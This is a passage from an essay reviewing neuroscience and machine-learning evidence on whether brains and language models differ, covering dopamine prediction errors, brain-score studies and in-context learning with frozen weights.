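Recording directly from the cortex avoids that problem. The commenter pointed out that neurons in the visual cortex respond most strongly to lines at particular angles, even in animals whose eyelids have been shut since before they could see. Byrnes could answer that the cortex has already been learning. Waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before the eyes open, and the cortex could learn from them as it would from images. Blocking these waves disrupts the development of the visual cortex. But the brain produces the waves itself, so whether their effect counts as learning or growth is partly a matter of definition.

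Brain organoids, which are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells, have no senses. In *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states*, van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues recorded spontaneous bursts of activity in them, each lasting a few hundred milliseconds. In eight human organoids, an average of 28% of the neurons fired in every burst, and these tended to fire in a consistent order. Slices of newborn mouse cortex produced similar sequences, but flat cultures of separated neurons, whose connections had formed without the brain's normal layout, did not.

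The organoid recordings show that developing tissue organises its own activity, which Byrnes's definition allows, since he accepts inborn architecture. They don't support the broader claim by UC Santa Cruz (2025), which announced the result as a sign that the brain is "preconfigured with instructions about how to navigate and interact with the world". An organoid has no body to control, so nobody can say whether its sequences of activity would help an animal more often than chance.

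Findings about the hippocampus come closer to testing the definition, because Byrnes uses the hippocampus as his model of a memory that starts empty. Van der Molen and colleagues cite work showing that in a mouse's third week of life, its hippocampus already produces sequences of activity like those it will later produce when the mouse runs along a track. More experience that week doesn't improve the sequences. The hippocampus could still be empty in Byrnes's sense if it attaches new places to these existing sequences. Zador similarly describes the cells that represent places as having an inborn tendency to form maps, with the maps of particular places being learned.

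The commenter also asked whether a brain is "initialised" when the first synapses form, when the senses begin to work, or at birth. Growth and learning overlap, so there is no obvious moment to check whether the connections are random. Byrnes suggested asking whether computer code that did what the cortex does, for the same reasons, would look like a learning-from-scratch algorithm. This is a sensible way to state the claim, but nobody can apply this test until someone has written the code.

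Even if Byrnes is right, learning from scratch would not separate brains from language models, whose weights also start out random. His definition also covers a blank flash drive. If Zador is right about the cortex, the criterion gives the opposite of the intended result, because a language model meets it and a brain does not.

The strong reading, which rules out earlier training on human text, does separate the two kinds of AGI, unless evolution counts as the brain's pretraining. Zador's arithmetic gives a rough idea of the limits of that comparison. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than 400 times the capacity of the human genome. Zador also says that animals inherit much less than a network that starts from another network's weights. The genome's few hundred megabytes may be extremely well selected, but they can't hold nearly as many facts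 as a pretrained model.

### Dopamine and prediction errors

The best-known evidence that brains use RL comes from dopamine neurons. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz recorded from these cells in monkeys given drops of fruit juice. An unexpected drop caused a burst of firing. Once a monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, the burst occurred at the signal and the juice had little effect. If the juice did not arrive, firing dropped below its normal rate at the time the juice was due.

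Schultz, Dayan and Montague showed in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997) that the prediction error in temporal-difference learning behaves the same way. With juice worth 1 and no discounting, the error takes the following values.

| Event | Reward r | Value before | Value after | Error δ | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected juice | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
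| Signal, after learning | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | Burst |
| Expected juice arrives | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Little change |
| Expected juice doesn't arrive | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Dip |

Starkweather and Uchida, in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Errors*, call the match between dopamine activity and reward prediction errors exceptional. This match matters for Byrnes's definition because the critic in an actor-critic system learns from this kind of error. If dopamine carries the error, the brain has at least one component of such a system.

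Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argued that the match is misleading. In their account, an animal does not constantly predict what will follow each cue. It waits until something important happens, then looks back for a cue that could have caused it. Bayes' rule converts what it learns into a prediction:

P(reward follows cue) = P(cue came before reward) × (rate of rewards ÷ rate of cues)

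Suppose an animal experiences 20 cues and 10 rewards in an hour, and a cue comes before 8 of the rewards. Looking back from the rewards, the probability that a cue came first is 0.8. Multiplying this by 10/20, the ratio of rewards to cues, gives 0.4, which matches the 8 out of 20 cues that led to a reward. In this account, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. The classic results fit both theories, so the team designed eleven tests on mice for which the theories predict different results.

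In the simplest test, mice that were new to experiments received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. Their dopamine response to the drops rose over time in every animal, although they had licked eagerly from the first drop. If dopamine signals prediction errors, the response should have started high, because the first drops should have been the most surprising, and fallen slightly as the mice came to expect sugar.

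Another test used a tone that came three seconds before the sugar. The dopamine response to the tone peaked by the time the mice began licking in anticipation, whereas in temporal-difference learning the two should grow together. Jeong and colleagues then lengthened the delay to nine seconds. The mice soon adjusted their licking, but the response to the tone did not fall significantly, although it should have fallen if later rewards count for less. The team concluded that dopamine conveys causal associations rather than prediction errors.

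That conclusion depends on which version of temporal-difference learning the mice might be using. The theory doesn't specify how an animal divides time into states, and different divisions lead to different predictions. In one of the eleven tests, the mice also received rewards without a cue, and their dopamine response to the cue fell. Jeong and colleagues said that the response would stay the same if dopamine signaled prediction errors, but that holds only if the learner ignores the time between trials.

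Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They gave mice extra rewards, sometimes without warning and sometimes after another cue. The rewards without warning reduced both licking and the dopamine response to the original cue, while the cued rewards reduced neither. This is a problem for the retrospective theory, because in both cases the original cue comes before a smaller share of all the rewards.

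In a 2025 conference poster from the same team, *Temporal difference learning models explain behavior and dopamine during contingency degradation*, Burrell, Murthy and colleagues argue that the older theory can explain both results. The response to a cue reflects how much the expected value rises when the cue appears. If the cue is worth 0.9 and unannounced rewards raise the value of waiting from 0.1 to 0.4, the rise shrinks from 0.8 to 0.5. Announced rewards have less effect because the mouse knows that no reward will come until it notices a cue.

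Supporters of the retrospective theory can answer that mice may treat two cues for the same reward as equivalent, as *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) suggests. Every announced reward would then still follow "a cue", which would protect the original association. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026), from the group that proposed the theory, reports that animals learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart, in proportion to the gap. The theory explains this naturally. If an animal averages over the past hour, a reward that comes once a minute is one of 60 pieces of evidence, while one that comes every ten minutes is one of six and should count ten times as much.

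The argument is still open, and it affects only part of Byrnes's claim. In both theories, animals learn from rewards, and in the retrospective theory they also build a map of causes, which a planner could use. But if the retrospective theory is correct, dopamine is no longer good evidence that the brain trains a critic by temporal differences.

### Planning in the two-step task

In *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues looked for planning in people's choices. Seventeen people each played a game 201 times in a brain scanner. They first chose between two symbols, A and B. A led to one pair of symbols, X, 70% of the time and to another pair, Y, 30% of the time. B did the reverse. They then picked a symbol from the pair they had reached, and either won money or didn't. The chance of winning with each of the four symbols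 in X and Y drifted between 25% and 75%, so the players had to keep learning.

The most informative rounds are those in which someone chooses A, lands unexpectedly on Y and wins. A model-free learner simply notes that choosing A ended in a win, so it becomes more likely to choose A again. A model-based learner realises that Y is now more attractive and that B is the better way to get there. Suppose the best symbol in X wins 60% of the time and the player now thinks that the best in Y wins 70%. The two choices are then worth

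A: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.63

B: 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.67

The model-based learner switches to B.

People used a mix of the two strategies. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but this effect was smaller after an unusual transition. On a scale from 0 for purely model-free to 1 for purely model-based, the median player scored 0.39. Activity in the ventral striatum, an area that receives a lot of dopamine, also reflected a mixture, and it was more model-based in people whose choices were more model-based. This surprised many researchers, who had expected the striatum's prediction errors to be purely model-free.

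The score of 0.39 may reflect the instructions as much as the brain. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), Feher da Silva and Hare reported that people relied almost entirely on model-based choices when a story explained the rules more clearly. They also showed that people who planned with a mistaken model of the game could appear partly model-free.

Both studies support the weak reading of the model-based RL criterion, since people learn from rewards and consider where their choices will lead. The strong reading also requires a learned critic that judges imagined outcomes, and correlations in brain scans can't establish that such a critic controls the choice. The game also doesn't resolve Karpathy's objection that people hardly use RL for solving problems, because looking one step ahead to see which pair of symbols will appear is much simpler than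 proving a theorem.

### Where the rewards come from

Prediction errors require a reward to predict, and in Byrnes's account the Steering Subsystem defines what counts as a reward. In an Asterisk essay, Marblestone cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues as support. They classified cells across the whole mouse brain by which genes were active, and found disproportionately many cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Yao and colleagues published a second mouse atlas the same year, in which they sorted cells into 5,322 groups. They found fewer but very different types of neuron in the upper part of the brain, which includes the cortex, and more types that were closely related in the lower part. Siletti and colleagues also found great diversity in the midbrain and hindbrain of adult humans.

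Marblestone reasons that a learning system needs only a generic scaffold and a learning rule, whereas an inborn reaction needs its own specialized parts. The genome cannot specify connections between individual neurons, but it can give two cell types molecular labels that make them connect. A region with hundreds of inborn circuits should therefore have many cell types, as these regions do.

The atlases fit Byrnes's division well, but they are indirect evidence for it. The brainstem and hypothalamus also control breathing, body temperature and hormones, which could require special cells without producing any rewards. The atlases also describe adult brains, so they can't show whether the cortex began with random connections.

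Experiments on particular circuits provide more detail about rewards. Marblestone describes how Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus involved in loneliness. Isolation creates an unpleasant state that makes the mouse look for company and interact more when it finds some. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a different group of hypothalamic neurons that combines a mouse's internal drive with social contact to control mating. Byrnes expects to find inborn social drives like these in the Steering Subsystem.

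Young songbirds show that an inborn reward can depend on something learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song, then practises its own thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons signal whether each note was closer to the remembered song or further from it, and these signals stop when the bird sings to a potential mate. The drive to match the remembered song may be inborn. In some animals, reward also involves more than one quantity. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre.

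This supports the first half of the strong reading well, that a built-in system keeps supplying rewards during life. The second half, that all purposeful behaviour depends on those rewards, goes beyond the evidence. In animals, it would be wrong if it included reflexes. A mouse could flee from a bird without ever having been rewarded for it, because the brainstem can produce the whole reaction. The claim only makes sense for behaviour that the Learning Subsystem produces, and nobody has tested it there by raising an animal with its rewards set to zero and the rest of its brain intact.

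### Learning while the connections stay fixed

Brains store lasting memories largely by changing synapses, the connections between neurons, which correspond roughly to a neural network's weights. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018) that some fast learning happens through neural activity instead. In their account, dopamine slowly adjusts the synapses of a circuit centred on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, over many related tasks. The circuit is recurrent, meaning that its activity feeds back into it, so it can keep track of recent actions and rewards. Eventually this activity can work as a learning procedure of its own, adapting to a new task within a few attempts while the synapses stay as they were.

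They tested the idea with an artificial recurrent network trained by actor-critic RL. One of the tasks came from Harry Harlow's experiments in the 1940s. Harlow showed monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which always had food under it, and gave them six tries before changing the objects. After hundreds of pairs, the monkeys needed only one try to find out which object was right. After training, with its weights frozen, the network did the same. It guessed on the first try with each new pair and was nearly always right from the second.

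The network also played the two-step game. Its training algorithm was model-free, but with its weights frozen it chose as a model-based learner would, switching choices after a win that followed an unusual transition. This makes the two-step results weaker evidence about the brain's algorithm. A person might show the same pattern because humans evolved a separate planning system, or because years of ordinary reward learning produced a circuit that behaves like one.

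The simulations show that the mechanism can work, and the activity of the network's units resembled recordings from monkeys' prefrontal neurons. But the simulations don't show how much of human learning happens this way. To test that, researchers would have to block changes in prefrontal synapses without disturbing the activity passing through them, then see whether an experienced animal could still learn a new task quickly.

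If Wang and colleagues are right, brains have a close counterpart to in-context learning, so adapting with fixed connections can't distinguish language models from brains. The difference would lie in the slower process that changes the connections. This process continues throughout an animal's life, but developers normally stop it before they release a language model.

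## Comparing brain recordings with language models

Wang and colleagues found that units in their artificial network behaved like neurons in monkeys. Other researchers have compared language models with human brains in a similar way, and many report a close match. This looks like a problem for Byrnes's claim that brains and language models run different kinds of algorithm, but how much of a problem depends largely on how researchers measure the match and what causes it.

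### How the comparison works

People read or listen to a text while researchers record their brain activity. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow in small cubes of tissue called voxels, and its signal lags several seconds behind neural activity. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) picks up magnetic fields outside the head and is much faster. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes that surgeons have placed on the surface of the brain, usually to treat epilepsy.

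The researchers then run the same text through a language model and save its activations. A transformer processes text in successive stages called layers, each with its own activations. GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 48 layers with 1,600 activations per token. For each voxel or electrode, a linear regression finds the coefficients that best convert one layer's activations into the recorded response:

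predicted response = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₆₀₀a₁₆₀₀

The a's are activations and the w's are the regression's coefficients. The language model's weights stay the same. With 1,600 coefficients and only a few hundred sentences, a regression can fit its training data perfectly even if the activations are unrelated to the brain's responses. Researchers therefore hold back part of the text, predict the brain's responses to it, and correlate the predictions with the recordings. Many call this correlation a brain score.

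Even a perfect model's predictions would have a correlation well below 1 with the recordings, because someone who reads the same sentence twice produces two different recordings. Researchers estimate the highest correlation this noise allows, called the noise ceiling, from how well the recordings agree with one another. If the ceiling is 0.32 and a model scores 0.24, the model reaches 75% of the ceiling. A model that reaches 100% has still not predicted everything the brain does, because a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the recordings.

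### The evidence for a match

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) tested 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. Ten people had read short passages during fMRI, five had read 52 separate sentences during ECoG, and five had listened to eight stories during fMRI. The ceilings were 0.32 for the passages, 0.17 for the sentences and 0.20 for the stories. GPT2-XL did best overall, reaching nearly 100% of the ceiling for the passages and sentences and 32% for the stories.

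Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. Brain scores showed no such relationship with skill at other language tasks, such as judging grammar. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the human language system is optimised for prediction. They were surprised that GPT2-XL averaged about 51% of the ceiling before training, with random weights. They suggested that the transformer's design was already somewhat brain-like, and that evolution might similarly have given the cortex a structure that makes language quick to learn.

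*Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (Caucheteux and King, 2022) used fMRI and MEG recordings from a much larger group, 102 people who each read 400 unconnected Dutch sentences. A middle layer of a typical transformer had a brain score of 0.048 on fMRI, against a ceiling of 0.060, and 0.041 on MEG, about twice the ceiling of 0.020. A score can exceed the ceiling because the ceiling came from predicting one person's recordings from other people's, which are also noisy. Across many transformers at different stages of training, accuracy at predicting words correlated with brain scores at 0.57 for fMRI and 0.77 for MEG. But the best transformers, which predicted 46% of words correctly, matched the brain less well than some that predicted only 32% or 43%.

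In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) looked for signs of prediction in the brain. Nine patients with epilepsy listened to a 30-minute podcast while electrocorticography (ECoG) recorded their brain activity. Fifty other people read the transcript and tried to guess each of its 5,113 words in advance. They were right 28% of the time on average, and their most common guess matched GPT-2's for about half the words.

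In the patients, brain activity carried information about a word up to 800 milliseconds before it began. When GPT-2 predicted the wrong word, brain activity before the word began matched that wrong prediction, and activity afterwards matched the word the patients heard. About 400 milliseconds after a word began, activity was stronger if GPT-2 had given the word a low probability. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that brains and language models both predict the next word, produce a surprise signal when the prediction fails, and represent words in context. They added that the internal mechanisms differ.

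*Brain-AI convergence* extends the argument from shared prediction by proposing that the neocortex, the cerebellum and text-generating AI all use a form of computation based on world models. It also proposes that brains and AI probably arrived at next-word prediction independently. If so, language models would already have an important part of what Byrnes calls brain-like AGI.

### Whether prediction causes the match

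Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, accept that better predictors of text match the brain better, but doubt that prediction is the reason. They compared 97 sets of activations from various language-processing networks with fMRI recordings of five people who each heard about five hours of podcasts. How well a set matched the recordings correlated at 0.847 with how well it predicted the next word, and just as strongly, at 0.864, with how easily it could be converted into the other 96 sets.

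Activations that better predicted those of an English-to-German translation network also tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.780. This would suggest, by the reasoning of Schrimpf and colleagues, that the brain is built to translate into German, although none of the five people spoke it fluently. Antonello and Huth think that text prediction is one of many ways to discover generally useful features of language, and that brains and language models share these features but not necessarily the goal of predicting text.

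Antonello and Huth also compared layers within GPT-2. The last layer is the best at predicting the next word, so in any part of the brain that predicts words, it should explain some activity that the other layers don't. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the ninth of the twelve layers matched the brain better, and the last layer explained nothing extra anywhere in the cortex. They don't treat this as evidence that the brain doesn't predict, because it might predict concepts instead of words. They find that idea plausible but too vague to test.

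Brain activity that comes before a word is harder to explain without prediction. In *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the podcast recordings and also analysed MEG recordings of people listening to about ten hours of stories. They found the same early signal, even after removing the influence of the previous eight words. They then trained a regression on activity 300 milliseconds after each word began, when the match was strongest, and applied it to earlier activity. The regression worked only on activity from, at most, the last 400 milliseconds before the word. Most of the early signal therefore doesn't come from the brain activating its usual pattern for a word in advance, although the brain could still represent its prediction in another pattern.

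The same team failed to reproduce a related result. *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2023) had reported that adding upcoming words to a model improved its match with fMRI recordings. In the faster recordings, adding the next word improved the match only after people had heard it.

### Leaky tests and simple features

Schrimpf and colleagues' scores have a more basic problem. The researchers randomly assigned individual sentences to the training and test data, so a test sentence could fall between two training sentences in the same passage. Brain activity changes slowly, and recordings made close together resemble each other whatever the person is reading. A model can therefore score well just by having similar activations for neighbouring sentences.

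In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) found that, on shuffled data, GPT2-XL never did significantly better than a model that contained no language at all. That model encoded only which passage, sentence or story each brain response came from and which responses were close together in time. When they repeated the tests with whole passages, sentences or stories held back, GPT-style models no longer consistently beat other designs. Among models that take context into account, better next-word prediction was no longer associated with a significantly higher brain score.

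Even on the fairer test, simple features explained most of GPT2-XL's success. The features were the position of a word or sentence, the number of words and, for the passages, a list of numbers for each word that stays the same whatever the context.

| Recordings | Share of GPT2-XL's fit explained by timing alone, shuffled test | Share explained by simple features, fairer test |
|---|---|---|
| Passages (fMRI) | Over 80% | Over 85% |
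| Sentences (ECoG) | Over 50% | Over 80% |
| Stories (fMRI) | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the analysis, reports that GPT2-XL explained only 3.2% of the variation in one passage experiment and 3.7% in the other, while a similar set of simple features explained 2.5% and 4.0%. Position and word count accounted for over 98% of the untrained GPT2-XL's fit, so its surprisingly good score is no longer evidence that the transformer's design is brain-like.

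Simple features can still reflect language processing. In the ECoG recordings, activity builds up over a sentence as people work out its meaning, so a word's position partly tracks their understanding. Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to these three sets of recordings. They reviewed 28 studies of other recordings and found only one that had shuffled its data. Caucheteux and King did not shuffle theirs, and Antonello and Huth found their strong correlation when they tested on a whole story held back from training. Larger studies therefore support the link between next-word prediction and brain scores reasonably well, but the cause of that link is still in dispute.

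### Newer tests

One reply to the sceptics is *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025). It found that the match persists when researchers greatly reduce the number of activations or use other measures of similarity, and that it is specific to models trained on human language. This makes it unlikely that any sufficiently large set of numbers would match the brain as well. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports that the match improves with model size. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* reports that the order of a model's layers corresponds to the order of the brain's responses over time.

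Some researchers now change the model and measure how its match with brain recordings changes, which is more informative than a single overall score. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) disabled parts of multilingual models and compared them with fMRI recordings of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) found that models specialised in one of six cognitive domains tended to match the brain system for their own domain best. These results suggest that the match has some internal structure, which would be hard to explain by sentence length and position.

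*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports the most negative recent result. Jia applied four strict tests to other MEG and ECoG recordings, and no language model passed any of them. But only 35 of 414 comparisons showed a positive correlation even before Jia applied the controls, far fewer than other teams' results would suggest, so the analysis may have been too insensitive to find a match. On one set of recordings, even one person's brain activity did not reliably match another's.

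Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, used one vision model at a time to generate artificial answers to a task, then fitted twenty models to those answers. The model that produced the answers didn't always fit them best. The wrong model can therefore score highest on this kind of test, even when the right one is among the candidates.

*Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* found that the brain responses that GPT-2 XL predicted badly mostly involved social and emotional understanding or physical common sense. Further training on texts about these subjects improved the match, so at least part of the gap came from what the model had learned and could be closed without a different algorithm.

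### Prediction without action or reward

Byrnes could accept every positive result here, because he agrees that brains learn by prediction and his objection concerns how predictions turn into behaviour. In most of these studies, people only read or listened. *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) also covers people speaking, but similarity between brain and model activity during speech wouldn't show why a speaker chose to say one thing rather than another.

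Most of the studies also leave out the parts of the brain where Byrnes expects the important differences. Schrimpf and colleagues took their main scores from the language areas of the cortex. Antonello and Huth analysed only the cortex, and the study of *The Little Prince* excluded everything beneath it. The dopamine neurons and the hypothalamus, which Byrnes considers essential to reward, are below the cortex. A language model would therefore probably get the same score in these studies whether or not it had a counterpart to the brain's critic.

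Even within the cortex, similar predictions can come from very different algorithms. *Linguistics and human brain* describes research using n-gram models, which estimate the next word from how often short sequences of words occur. An n-gram model is little more than a table of counts, yet its estimates of how surprising a word is also predict brain responses. A modern language model matches the brain in much more detail, which is some evidence that both have learned similar representations of language. These representations could form part of a world model, but model-based RL also needs a way to evaluate predicted outcomes and act on them.

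These studies provide even less evidence about learning over a lifetime, because they compare a finished model with an adult brain. Hosseini and colleagues came closest to studying development by training GPT-2-style models on about as much language as a child hears. The models reached high brain scores on the passage recordings, but those scores do not establish that they learned brain-like representations from a realistic amount of experience. The team used shuffled data, and on the same kind of test, Hadidi and colleagues' timing model, which had not learned from any text, did as well as a fully trained GPT2-XL.

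## Can a model with frozen weights keep learning?

A language model with frozen weights can keep learning in the weak sense, because in-context learning is enough. Byrnes thinks it will never do so in the strong sense, in which each new subject builds on the last. The evidence is mostly mathematical arguments and small experiments. The mathematical arguments start from a close resemblance between reading examples and training on them.

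### One step of training inside one layer

A forward pass is one run of the input through all of a network's layers. Suppose the input contains pairs of numbers, x and y, and the model has to predict y for a new x. Gradient descent would fit a rule, y = wx, by starting with a guess for w and moving it in the direction that reduces the error on the examples. If the error is half the sum of the squared differences,

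L(w) = ½ Σ (w x_i − y_i)²

then its slope is Σ (w x_i − y_i) x_i. At w = 0, the slope is −Σ y_i x_i. One step against the slope, with a learning rate η (eta) that sets the size of the step, gives

w = η Σ y_i x_i

The prediction for a new input, x_q, is w times x_q:

prediction = η Σ y_i (x_i · x_q)

With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.2, the sum of y_i x_i is 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10, so w = 0.2 × 10 = 2. For a new input of 3, the prediction is 6, which is exactly right because y is twice x in both examples.

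A transformer can compute the same sum with attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens. Each token has a query, a key and a value. The layer multiplies the current token's query by the key of every token it can see, then adds up the values in proportion to the results. Standard attention also rescales those results so that they add up to one. Linear attention leaves that step out, and its output is

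output = Σ value_i (key_i · query)

If the values are the y's, the keys are the x's and the query is x_q, this is the prediction from gradient descent without the factor η, which the layer's weights can supply. In the example, the first pair contributes 2 × (1 × 3) = 6 and the second contributes 4 × (2 × 3) = 24. Multiplying their sum, 30, by η = 0.2 gives 6. The layer gives the same answer as one step of training would, but none of its own weights change.

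*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) introduced this construction and showed that further layers can take further gradient steps. A learning rate of 0.2 happens to be ideal for those two examples. With 0.1, the first layer reaches only w = 1 and an answer of 3. It also subtracts w's prediction from each y, which leaves 1 and 2. The second layer computes the same sum on these remainders and adds 0.1 × (3 + 12) = 1.5, bringing the answer to 4.5. Every later layer halves the remaining error, so the answer after five layers is about 5.81.

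Von Oswald and colleagues then trained small transformers on random problems of this kind to see whether training would produce the same solution. It did for a single layer of linear attention. Once they had corrected for scale, the layer's weights matched the construction, and its errors grew in the same way as gradient descent's when the test inputs were larger than the training inputs. Networks with two or five layers did better than two or five steps of plain gradient descent, because they also transformed the inputs between steps. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, on a standard kind of random linear problem, a single layer of linear attention cannot do better than one step of gradient descent.

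These networks are tiny, and the problems are far simpler than language. The match was looser with standard attention. When x and y arrived as separate tokens, as they would in ordinary text, a two-layer network used its first layer to pair them, leaving only one layer for a learning step. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, trained models similar to GPT-2 on functions of one variable and found that they stopped generalising beyond certain boundary values, which linear regression would not do. Large language models may therefore learn from their context in other ways too. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their account to explain only a limited part of this learning.

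### Imitating a learner

Byrnes accepts that a transformer can imitate a few steps of learning like this, but in March 2026 he argued that it cannot imitate millions of them. His example is the deep Q-network, an RL system from 2013 that plays Atari games. It estimates the future reward from each possible action, and temporal-difference learning corrects its weights as it plays. It starts by playing at random and improves without ever seeing an expert play.

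Suppose developers train a transformer to predict each move a deep Q-network makes over a million rounds of learning the game Breakout. They then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play by choosing the most likely next move. It could copy the play it was trained on. But if the deep Q-network continued for another ten million moves, it might find new strategies, and Byrnes thinks the frozen transformer would not.

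During those ten million moves, the deep Q-network would keep changing its weights, and each change would depend on earlier ones. The transformer would have to reproduce the effect of all these changes in its activations. An imitator with unlimited computing power could search every possible program until it found the deep Q-network's learning algorithm, then run it, but a transformer can learn only functions that its forward pass can compute. If each layer took one step of gradient descent, the 48 layers of GPT2-XL would take 48 steps in a pass. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will do after millions of steps is to run it and actually change the weights.

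He applies the same argument to people. A language model can imitate someone as they are today, and it can imitate the same person after a month of studying category theory. He doubts that it can imitate the month of study itself, at least in a way that would also work for years of study in a field missing from the training data. He also believes that RL can't teach a frozen model to do this, which makes his claim much broader than the Breakout example. The claim doesn't apply to systems that change their weights during use.

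### The linear-algebra test

Byrnes proposes a more concrete thought experiment for language models. Developers would remove linear algebra and everything that depends on it from the training data, then train a model from scratch. They would then put one or more linear algebra textbooks into its context window and ask it difficult questions that the books don't answer directly, or ask it to develop the subject further. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail.

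Linear algebra has many concepts, such as matrices, rank, determinants and eigenvectors, and a typical textbook sentence connects one to another. For example, a student might read that multiplying by an elementary matrix has the same effect as a row operation. This means nothing to someone who has never come across a matrix or a row operation. A human student's brain changes over weeks or months of study, so a sentence that made no sense in the first week makes sense later. The model's weights do not change as it reads the textbook. Byrnes thinks even the working notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, who helped create the subject in the nineteenth century, would not help the model.

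He sees signs of the same weakness in existing models. Developers spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, and he expects models to fail more often on private code with many interlocking parts that resemble nothing on the internet. Both points fit his theory, but they also fit the milder view that models can learn from context, but less efficiently than in training.

The discussion under his post was mainly about how much a model can work out in one forward pass. Within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Information computed in layer 7 at the 12th token can reach layer 8 at the 72nd token, but never layer 4. If understanding eigenvectors depends on understanding matrix multiplication, which depends on understanding matrices, the model has to work through these ideas in successive layers, and a longer context window adds only tokens, not layers.

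A commenter replied that the model doesn't have to do all this in one pass. Each token it writes goes back in at the first layer, so a thousand tokens of reasoning in a 48-layer model allow a chain of up to 48,000 layers of computation. The model could work out what a matrix is, write down an explanation and use it from then on. It could also use its activations for the text so far, which the software stores to avoid recomputing them. In the commenter's view, adding to these stored activations has much the same effect on the next token as updating the weights.

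Another reader pointed out that the stored activations help less than this suggests. When the model processes a new token, its early layers can use only what the early layers computed for previous tokens. The deep layers' results can reach the early layers only through the token the model outputs. A choice among 50,000 possible tokens carries at most about 16 bits, whereas each layer of GPT2-XL has 1,600 activations per token. The commenter agreed with this description but thought language models might manage despite the limit.

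Byrnes answered that the model's notes are just more text of the same kind as the textbooks. Every pass uses the same weights, so the model has to read both the books and its notes "with fresh eyes", and make sense of them within that pass, before it can write a useful token. The books probably already include the sort of explanation the commenter had in mind, and if no text could explain eigenvectors to this model in one pass, its own notes couldn't either.

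The commenter replied that such a text might exist, because RL could train a model to write it. A model rewarded for succeeding at long tasks might learn to invent analogies that suit its own early layers. It might also write several explanations of a difficult idea and switch to another when one wasn't working. This could be messy and extremely inefficient, but so was the human discovery of linear algebra. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this. They also suggested that AI could automate AI research without learning anything so unfamiliar, because fields such as statistics and deep learning already supply most of the concepts.

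One reader who found Byrnes convincing still raised an objection. They imagined changing the transformer so that its first layer could read the final layer's activations for the previous token. The frozen weights could then contain only a general method of learning, and the activations could contain the understanding of linear algebra. Wang and colleagues' model of the prefrontal cortex learned in much this way, but only on simple tasks. The reader also asked why written reasoning couldn't serve the same purpose, if one small change to the design would be enough.

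### What is proved and what is conjecture

Only some of the claims in this exchange have been proved. A single forward pass has limited depth because a transformer is designed with a fixed sequence of layers. Complexity theorists have also proved that, if the network's numbers have limited precision, a forward pass belongs to TC⁰, the class of computations that circuits of a fixed depth can carry out, with only their width growing as the input gets longer. A transformer therefore cannot simulate an arbitrarily long process in one pass unless some shortcut reaches the same result in a few parallel steps.

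A model can sometimes match the result of many gradient descent steps with fewer layers. A reader of Byrnes's post described the limit as roughly one step per layer, but von Oswald and colleagues' construction shows only that a layer can do one step, not that it can do no more. Their deeper networks outperformed plain gradient descent with one step per layer, and in the worked example a better learning rate let one layer do what would otherwise have taken many. No one in the exchange proved that learning linear algebra or how to play Breakout takes more serial steps than a large model has layers.

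In principle, a transformer that can write as much as it needs and read it back can carry out any computation one step at a time, so written reasoning removes the depth limit. Byrnes accepts this but considers it trivial, since the model could follow the steps without understanding what they achieve. His conclusion therefore depends on two claims besides limited depth: that a model must understand its notes within a single pass to use them well, and that no practical training would teach it another way. Both are conjectures, as is the commenter's claim that RL might succeed.

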